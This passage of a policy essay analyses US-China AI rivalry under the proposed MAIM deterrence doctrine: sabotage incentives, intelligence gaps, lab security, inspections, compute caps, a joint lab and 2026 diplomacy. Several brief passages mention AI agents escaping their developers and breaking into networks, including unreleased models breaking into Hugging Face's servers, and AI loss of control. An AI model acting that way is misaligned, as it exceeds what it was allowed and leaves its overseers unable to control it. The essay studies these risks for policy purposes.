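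China would still need enough chips to use what it stole. With much less compute, it could have the same model and still fall further behind, as Delaney acknowledges. A recursion would make this worse because the stolen model would soon be out of date and China would have to keep stealing new ones. Copying is therefore a good alternative to sabotage while progress is fairly gradual, but a poor one during a recursion, which is the scenario that most worries supporters of MAIM.

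Better security at American companies could prevent China from stealing their models. China would then have to choose between accepting the American lead and attacking to end it. Hendrycks and Khoja expect a similar problem with Russia, which has little advanced AI of its own. If Moscow lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their best models, it might prefer a preventive war. Stronger security would also make sabotage harder and deprive China of some information about when to attack, so its overall effect on the risk of an attack is uncertain.

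For now, copying seems the more likely Chinese response. American companies have accused Chinese developers of large-scale distillation, and released Chinese models are close enough to the frontier that catching up looks possible. Mazarr finds in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that most reports on Chinese official thinking describe a gradual contest in which the wide use of AI matters as much as having the best model. Chinese leaders who see the competition this way would not think they were about to lose decisively.

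### Whether Washington would attack a hidden project

The United States is closer to the poorly informed side of the example, at least when it looks for secret Chinese projects. American analysts can test Chinese open-weight models thoroughly, but cannot tell from them whether the Chinese government has quietly taken over a company or begun a project of its own. The absence of visible signs is therefore only weak evidence that no secret project exists.

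Weak evidence is a poor basis for a war with a nuclear power. *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a RAND commentary by Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), criticises the MAIM proposal. As Mazarr summarises their argument, it is hard to imagine intelligence about the other side's AI that would be reliable enough to justify starting a war, partly because there is no obvious threshold for launching one. Leaders would also have to explain the decision to allies and voters who remember the failed search for Iraqi weapons of mass destruction.

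Washington would also struggle to carry out such an attack, because it has to know where a hidden project is to sabotage it. If it knows only that a secret project probably exists, it can bomb or hack the large data centers and chip factories it has already found, most of which serve ordinary customers. Attacking them would do enormous harm to the Chinese economy and might leave the secret project running. *K* would be high and *q* low, so even a fairly worrying report would not justify the attack.

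Mazarr and the other RAND critics doubt that either country could carry out a decisive non-nuclear attack, since each has hundreds of AI-related targets on its own territory. Hendrycks and Khoja disagree because the most advanced AI depends on a few enormous data centers and a fragile supply of chips. The two views partly concern different goals. Destroying a country's whole AI industry would require hundreds of successful strikes, but delaying one company's training run by a few months might require only one. Because China is short of chips, the second kind of attack would do more damage there, if the attacker can find the right site.

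The shortage also makes a hidden project less likely to be far ahead, so Washington has reason to start with a low estimate of *p*. That estimate could rise if Chinese companies made a breakthrough in efficiency, or if American leaders became convinced that secrecy itself proved bad intentions. In the illustrative example, when the stakes are very high, raising the starting estimate from 1 percent to 10 percent is enough to make the poorly informed side attack without an alarm.

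Washington might have a stronger motive to strike after winning the race than during it. Burdette and Demelash find that a preventive war is relatively more likely to be fought to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. Mueller also considers a state that has developed AGI and wants to keep its advantage. Such a state might expect its new AI to make attacks more effective and to protect it from retaliation, which would raise *q* and lower *K*. The United States is ahead, so this argument mostly concerns American behaviour. Poor knowledge of China could then be especially dangerous, because a government trying to keep its monopoly would fear any project that might soon match its own.

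Sabotage is a more plausible response today than a missile strike. The United States could hack a suspicious Chinese data center, or slip faulty parts into its supply chain, on evidence far too weak to justify a strike. If it did so after every alarm, and its intelligence were as bad as in the example, more than four-fifths of its targets would be harmless. China would see repeated attacks on ordinary companies and might conclude that the United States was trying to cripple its economy.

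### What each side would gain from a mutual threat

Supporters of MAIM hope that the threat of sabotage will keep both countries from bidding for dominance. Whether it does depends on how likely the rival is to detect and stop a bid, and on how much worse it is to suffer an attack than to hold back. Let *s* be the chance that the rival stops the bid, *G* the gain from success, and *C* the extra loss from being sabotaged, both compared with not trying. A bid is attractive if

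(1 − *s*) × *G* > *s* × *C*.

Suppose each side attacks after every alarm. With the numbers in the illustrative example, China would detect an American bid 90 percent of the time and stop it in 60 percent of those cases, so *s* is 0.54. The probability that the United States would stop a Chinese bid is 0.6 × 0.3, or 0.18. *C* would therefore have to be at least 0.85 times *G* to deter the United States, and about 4.6 times *G* to deter China.

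A state that its rival can see clearly is therefore easier to deter and gains less from a bargain in which both sides hold back. In the example, the United States would give up a bid with a 46 percent chance of escaping sabotage in return for a promise that China could break with an 82 percent chance of escaping sabotage. China's bid would be less likely to succeed even without sabotage because China has less compute, so the real imbalance may be smaller. But an American president might reasonably object to accepting that imbalance while the United States is ahead.

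The RAND critics raise a more basic objection about *C*. They write that halting a programme "would entail essentially the same costs" as losing it to sabotage. If so, *C* is close to zero and a government loses almost nothing by continuing, however good its rival's intelligence is. Mazarr adds that a country that reached superintelligence before being attacked might be able to prevent the attack, so both sides would have a reason to hurry.

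Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat would be useful even against a government determined to race. Rivals could begin with limited sabotage and make clear that worse would follow. The racing government would have to spend heavily on protecting its data centers, leaving less money for research. If it refused to negotiate and kept fortifying the data centers, other states would have better evidence of what it intended. These effects make *C* larger than the critics allow, but they are still greatest for projects that the rival can find.

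The RAND critics also fear that MAIM would make each side examine the other's AI with near-paranoid intensity, which could create a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Arnold similarly warns in AI Frontiers that poor observability and sudden advances could lead to mistaken attacks. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that these dangers are real but deny that MAIM creates them. They argue that rational states would have the same fears in any race for superintelligence, and that those fears would be harder to control without agreed ways to signal and escalate.

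Poor visibility would be dangerous even without MAIM. In the illustrative example, neither government has adopted any doctrine, and the poorly informed side still attacks because of what it believes about the stakes. But a doctrine could change the values in the example. Hendrycks and Khoja expect governments to accept sabotage more readily as they come to understand superintelligence, and say that states would then find it easy to justify. This would reduce the political damage from attacking, and so lower *K*. If intelligence did not also improve, a government that had held back because its alarms were unreliable might start to act on them.

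Another RAND paper finds that restraint is difficult even when neither country misjudges the other. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, models the American and Chinese race as a prisoner's dilemma. Each country does better by sabotaging its rival, whatever the rival does, although both would grow faster if they cooperated. Adding powerful new weapons, repeated rounds or the option of a preemptive strike to the model makes the rivalry less stable. Cooperation becomes possible when the model includes shared dangers, such as misuse of AI or loss of control over it. MAIM's supporters also cite loss of control as a reason for restraint.

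Facing the same danger would not enable either country to check what the other was doing. Delaney thinks the United States would be more willing to back down if China also stopped racing, and that China would probably be willing to stop if it were frightened enough to attack. But Washington would want proof that Chinese research had stopped. Without it, backing down would look like handing China the lead, and Delaney's estimate of a 60 percent chance that the United States would back down would probably be too high.

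China has its own reason to care about this imbalance. In the example, a harmless Chinese project sets off an American alarm six times as often as a harmless American project sets off a Chinese one. Secrecy would help Beijing if it were making a bid for dominance, but otherwise it would mainly expose ordinary Chinese companies to mistaken attacks and make it harder for Beijing to persuade Washington to stop.

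## Proposals to make the two sides more or less visible

The American government's simplest options change only what China can see, because it can press AI companies to guard their secrets better but cannot make China reveal more. To see more of China's AI progress, the United States needs better spies or an agreement that China is willing to keep.

### Securing American labs completely

The consultancy Gladstone AI wants to shut Chinese spies out altogether. In *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), it describes all US frontier labs as "almost certainly CCP-penetrated", meaning the Chinese Communist Party has sources inside them, and says the stakes are too high to let this continue. It also points to growing calls for the government to help secure AI research, including a recommendation for a new Manhattan Project from a commission that advises Congress on China.

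Security at the top of RAND's five-level scale would prevent China from obtaining weights, source code and training methods. But it would also deny Beijing the private test results and plans that could show whether a company was near an intelligence recursion. Chinese analysts would have to rely on what the companies publish, and would learn of events inside them weeks or months late.

Washington would see no more of China than before, so both governments could be guessing about each other's progress. If China's intelligence became as poor as America's in the illustrative example, China would raise six times as many false alarms, and its chance of stopping an American bid for dominance would fall from 54 to 18 percent. Americans who want to win the race would welcome being harder to deter, but supporters of MAIM would not.

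The transition could be dangerous. RAND thought the strongest protection might take about five years to develop, and during that time China would have a reason to steal what it could. Beijing might also take the new secrecy as a sign of a bid for dominance, much as Flyorov inferred from the silence of Western physicists that they were building a bomb.

### Leaving room for a rival to watch

Some supporters of MAIM would rather leave Beijing able to see into American labs. Delaney lists stopping short of the highest security as one option for people who favour the doctrine, and Hendrycks has suggested protecting labs against terrorists rather than superpowers. A company that followed this advice would keep out criminals and most insiders, but accept that China's intelligence services could get in if they tried hard enough. Beijing could then check its fears against evidence, and American executives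 would know that they probably couldn't keep a recursion secret.

But a spy who breaks in to read test results may also be able to copy the model's weights. China might then guard its copy badly, or a corrupt official might sell it, and the model could reach the terrorists Hendrycks wants to keep out. Other governments with capable hackers could use the same security gap.

A company could try to secure its weights tightly and protect its plans less. Cathedral's agents reached Anthropic's meeting notes and internal messages but, by Anthropic's account, not its weights. Beijing might learn from such notes when a company intended to start a recursion, but MAIM also requires the ability to disrupt one, which the notes would not provide. Beijing would also have to consider whether the Americans had left the notes for it to find. Beria distrusted even genuine documents that Soviet spies had taken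 great risks to obtain, and he would have had more reason to distrust documents that were easy to get.

In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller includes deliberate vulnerability among the ways to reassure a rival, but he sees practical difficulties. American AI infrastructure is so large and redundant that the government would struggle to make it vulnerable enough. Private companies own most of it and have commercial reasons to resist. Mueller adds that vulnerability reassures a rival only if the rival believes it could do enough damage to enforce good behaviour. He thinks nuclear weapons may be a special case because a few warheads do so much harm and physics makes missile defence difficult.

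Leaving American labs open would also not reduce Chinese secrecy. The present imbalance would remain, and the United States would have to accept it in exchange for a calmer China.

### Better intelligence and tougher targets

Michael Mazarr's plan, Resilient Equilibrium, is meant to reduce the danger without asking either country to expose itself to attack. He expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps and at different times in different fields, so that neither country would face a single moment when it had to strike or lose. The two governments would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. The United States would also learn as much as it could about Chinese AI, invest enough to avoid falling decisively behind, and make its society and infrastructure harder to damage.

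Neither country would learn anything about the other's AI from the promises. Mazarr admits that the two governments trust each other too little for promises to solve the problem, and treats the promises as a baseline for further measures. If one country broke its promise through covert sabotage, the other might be unable to prove it.

Better intelligence would directly reduce the American disadvantage. Mazarr expects intelligence on AI to become more important than intelligence on foreign armies as AI advances. He also wants intelligence agencies to look for accidents and misuse, and to be able to identify who carried out an attack. An AI agent that escaped its developers and broke into American networks could easily look like a Chinese operation, so identifying the source correctly might prevent retaliation against the wrong party.

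A modest improvement in American intelligence might not be enough. In the game that Jelnov and colleagues analysed, somewhat better intelligence made a secret bomb more likely, and the likelihood fell only once accuracy passed a threshold. Beijing could also respond to more American spying by closing more databases and keeping more researchers at home.

Mazarr's plan centers on resilience. He would defend data centers against physical and virtual attack, add spare capacity, and prepare the country to keep working through disruption. He argues that MAIM reverses Cold War deterrence. In his account, peace depended on neither superpower being able to strike first and escape retaliation, whereas MAIM would make the threat of a first strike permanent.

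In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) also put resilience ahead of winning or slowing the AI race. They propose strengthening the American AI industry against attack and developing defences against an adversary's AI-enabled weapons, so that the United States could avoid disaster however AI develops.

This approach especially helps a government that knows little about its rival's progress. If the United States could survive a Chinese breakthrough, missing a secret project would do it less harm, and it would have less reason to attack on weak evidence. Tougher American data centers would make a Chinese attack less likely to succeed, and so would leave American companies freer to race.

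However, Mazarr's protective measures include hiding and dispersing AI infrastructure. If China did the same with its data centers, his intelligence goal would be harder to reach. Mueller warns that a country cannot maximise both protection against attack and the vulnerability that reassures a rival. But he finds that most protective measures add little to a country's power to attack, so they need not alarm anyone. Spare power equipment, backup copies of models and faster repairs would make sabotage less effective and would not require hiding any buildings.

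### Agreeing to be transparent

Sarah Kreps argues for a faster, more open race in which governments could follow each other's progress through information such as published test results, disclosures about models and figures for the compute that developers use. Her case does not depend on inspectors, but in her chapter of Kreps and colleagues she suggests that governments could check some of this information by tracking compute, auditing hardware and measuring energy use. She also thinks open-weight models help, because outsiders can examine them.

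Energy records can show that a data center is busy but not how capable the resulting model is. Published tests provide some of that information for models on sale. Neither would reveal a small team that had found a much better method and was trying it on ordinary hardware.

Kreps acknowledges that openness creates a prisoner's dilemma. Both countries would be safer if each could follow the other's progress. But if only one opens up, it gives away knowledge and gets none back, and fear of that outcome may lead both to hide. She thinks democracies may gain something from openness, such as closer alliances, whereas China might decide that secrecy gives it an advantage. Cheating is also easier than with missiles, because anyone can copy or conceal code. Kreps proposes moving in small steps that each side can verify, so that if one country cheated at an early step, the other would have lost little.

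The United States would start such talks with little information to trade. American companies already publish much of what Kreps wants, and California requires some of it by law, so China can get it without disclosing anything in return. The United States would have to offer something else, such as access to chips. Full security at American labs would make the information there worth trading, but only after China had lost access to it.

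Inspections could reveal more than voluntary disclosure, but Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, specialists in arms control, think inspections would reveal too much. In another chapter of the volume, they place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control. Military and civilian uses of AI look almost identical, so inspectors would need to examine a system closely to tell them apart. Because AI is also used throughout the economy and much of the armed forces, that examination would expose secrets unrelated to the agreement.

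Nuclear technology avoids the second problem. The International Atomic Energy Agency can inspect a power station without learning much about the country's conventional forces. An equivalent agency for AI would probably need to see a developer's algorithms, its training data and how it uses its models. A rival could use that knowledge to copy the model or find weaknesses in weapons that depend on it. Vaynman and Volpe conclude that governments would rather compete than accept that risk, even if both would benefit from restraint.

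METR's work at Anthropic suggests a partial solution. Its staff saw confidential data and published a conclusion but left out most of the best evidence. Two rival governments might agree to let trusted experts do the same. But both governments would have to trust the experts, and Beijing has little reason to trust a Californian nonprofit about whether an American company is close to recursive self-improvement.

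Vaynman and Volpe instead propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies. Its members would agree to make military AI recognisable, for example with special hardware, verifiable watermarks or distinct safety procedures. Companies might join to win government contracts, keep access to profitable markets and get help with the cost of compliance. Rivals could then tell more easily which weapons used AI, but they would learn little about how close a lab was to superintelligence. Vaynman and Volpe worry less about this because they expect commercial developers to publicise their breakthroughs, but the internal models of 2026 make that assumption harder to accept.

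### Using threats to win inspections

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang suggest that the threat of sabotage would give states the leverage to demand inspections, so that they would not have to rely on spying alone. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that favours halting the development of frontier AI, argues in *Refining MAIM* (2025) that this is circular. A government that threatens to sabotage a project for crossing a red line needs inspections to know whether the project has crossed it, but it can get those inspections only by making a successful threat.

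A government that cannot see a rival's AI project could try to force disclosure by threatening something it can see, such as ordinary data centers or assets unrelated to AI. MIRI calls this unprecedented and compares it to blackmail, which states have good reason to resist. Anything the rival disclosed under such pressure would also need very careful checking. The problem is worse for the United States than for China, because China can probably name the American site it would attack, while the United States would be threatening Chinese companies over a project that might not exist.

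MIRI adds that inspections might come too late or show too little. Hendrycks would draw the red line at a recursion, but by then a state might be able to turn a system it was using for permitted work, such as writing software, into a cyberweapon that could disable a nuclear arsenal. Even developers cannot predict how good their next model will be at finding software flaws. They can also make a model considerably more capable after its main training, so an inspector's report could soon be out of date.

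### Red lines at chips and data centers

MIRI would draw the line much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or the concentration of enough compute to train a frontier model. Factories and large data centers are easier to monitor than research, and a violation would give more warning. The aim would also change from policing advanced AI to preventing it. MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky similarly called in *TIME* in 2023 for an international moratorium whose members would be willing to bomb a rogue data center.

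A simple formula shows how a limit on chips could buy time. The time *t* that a training run takes is

*t* = *C* / (*n* × *f* × *u*),

where *C* is the number of operations, *n* the number of chips, *f* the number of operations a chip can perform each second and *u* the share of that speed it reaches in practice. Suppose that *f* is 10¹⁵, about the speed of Nvidia's H100 chip, and *u* is 40 percent. A run of 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in China's draft export controls, would take 29 days on 100,000 chips and about 290 days on 10,000. If a treaty limited each data center to 10,000 chips, a developer that obeyed it would need more than nine months for the run. One that broke it would have to build or enlarge a data center, and satellites might notice.

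More efficient training would weaken the limit. By the same formula, 10,000 chips could complete the main training stage of GLM-5 in about three weeks. Governments would have to keep lowering the limit as methods improved and prevent developers from linking several permitted sites. They would also need a reliable count of each other's chips, which the United States doesn't have for China.

The greatest obstacle is what both countries would give up. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, explain that cutting nuclear weapons is easier because a government that builds fewer missiles can spend the money on hospitals or schools, whereas one that gives up frontier AI also loses the medical, scientific and economic benefits it expects from the same models. MIRI accepts that its approach would delay some of those benefits but considers the delay worthwhile.

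American companies would also lose more than their Chinese rivals under a low cap, because they have more compute and have committed hundreds of billions of dollars to buying more.

### A joint laboratory

Goldstein and Salib propose that the two countries develop advanced AI together. A model is software, so the leading country could let the other catch up at once by sending it a copy. But a promise to share would not be credible, because either government could keep its best model secret and hand over a weaker one.

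Goldstein and Salib propose merging two leading labs, such as OpenAI and DeepSeek, and giving the merged lab enough researchers, money and compute to remain the best in the world. It would train a single base model and adapt it separately for each country. American and Chinese researchers would exchange ideas constantly, which Goldstein and Salib compare to the way secrets spread at Silicon Valley house parties. Rival companies regard such leaks as a problem, but two governments that needed to advance together would want them.

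They would also divide the computing power for running models roughly equally, so that neither country could run far more copies than the other.

Each government could then watch the frontier from the inside, but it would still need to know that the other had no better lab in secret. A secret lab could start with the joint model and improve it. The joint lab would attract much of the talent, which would make a secret rival harder to staff. But once AI can do research by itself, a government could use its share of the computing power to run automated researchers and would need far fewer people.

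The plan would also require both governments to reverse current policies. China restricts foreign travel by its leading AI specialists, and the United States is trying to preserve its advantage in compute, which an equal division would eliminate.

### What Washington and Beijing had agreed by December 2026

The two governments have begun with much smaller steps. Roytburg (2026) reported in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that they held their first AI dialogue in September 2026, while Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails. At the end of Xi's state visit to Washington that month, they announced that they would continue the dialogue and create a channel for communicating about AI incidents.

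*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) quotes both governments' statements, which are almost identical except for the name of the technology. The White House used "super intelligence" (SI), Trump's preferred term for all AI. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House said both sides had agreed to use this term. But the Chinese government wrote "AI", and *Urgent* (Xinhua, 2026) used "artificial intelligence". The "Super Intelligence Dialogue", as the US calls it, is not specifically about AI that far exceeds humans.

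In the dialogue, the governments agreed to exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI. This would help each understand what the other fears, which might correct some mistakes about intentions, but it would not reveal how far any project had progressed.

The incident channel could carry more specific information. Bessent said either government should be able to promptly warn of serious incidents involving its models. Berkowitz noted in September that the governments had not made clear which incidents would qualify or what they would tell each other. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported in mid-November that public statements also did not explain who would staff it or what would happen after an alert.

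A warning might reveal that a company had a powerful internal model. For example, one of the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face's servers in July was unreleased. OpenAI disclosed that case itself, so an American warning through the channel might have added little. A Chinese warning about a similar incident could give Washington information it couldn't get any other way, but Beijing would have to hear about the incident from the company and then choose to report it. Nobody would have a reason to send a warning about a secret project that was going well.

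The channel may be most useful for preventing retaliation for an accident. If a Chinese company's AI agent broke into an American power grid, Beijing could tell Washington that it had not ordered an attack. Washington would have only Beijing's word for this, but it might wait for more evidence before retaliating. The governments also agreed in September to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Analysts told the network that the new working groups could help keep disputes from escalating, although the summit had produced no major breakthroughs.

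On 10 November, Bessent said he also expected the countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he wanted the dialogue to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". Common testing methods would make each country's published scores easier for the other to interpret, which might narrow the disagreements about how far China is behind. But Bessent spoke only of methods and did not mention sharing results for models still in development.

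Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, and Trump announced that they had agreed on joint guardrails for AI. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) adds that the leaders discussed superintelligence but not a specific definition of it. Trump gave no details of the guardrails, so it is unclear whether they would require either country to disclose anything. Euronews published *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) the same day.

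On his return, Bessent gave more detail about one agreement, saying the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that neither country should launch a major operation without human involvement. According to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026), neither side has explained how this will work. The agreement would be very hard to verify, since an outsider observing a missile launch could not tell whether a person had approved it. It also concerns the use of AI in war, and would not limit or reveal anyone's progress towards superintelligence.

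Three days before the summit, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centers. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes Bessent as saying that the United States had "curtailed" such remote access. The new limits may slow Chinese developers, but they could also deprive Washington of the information it can get from servers that Chinese companies rent abroad. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where they also have to settle the future of their tariff truce.
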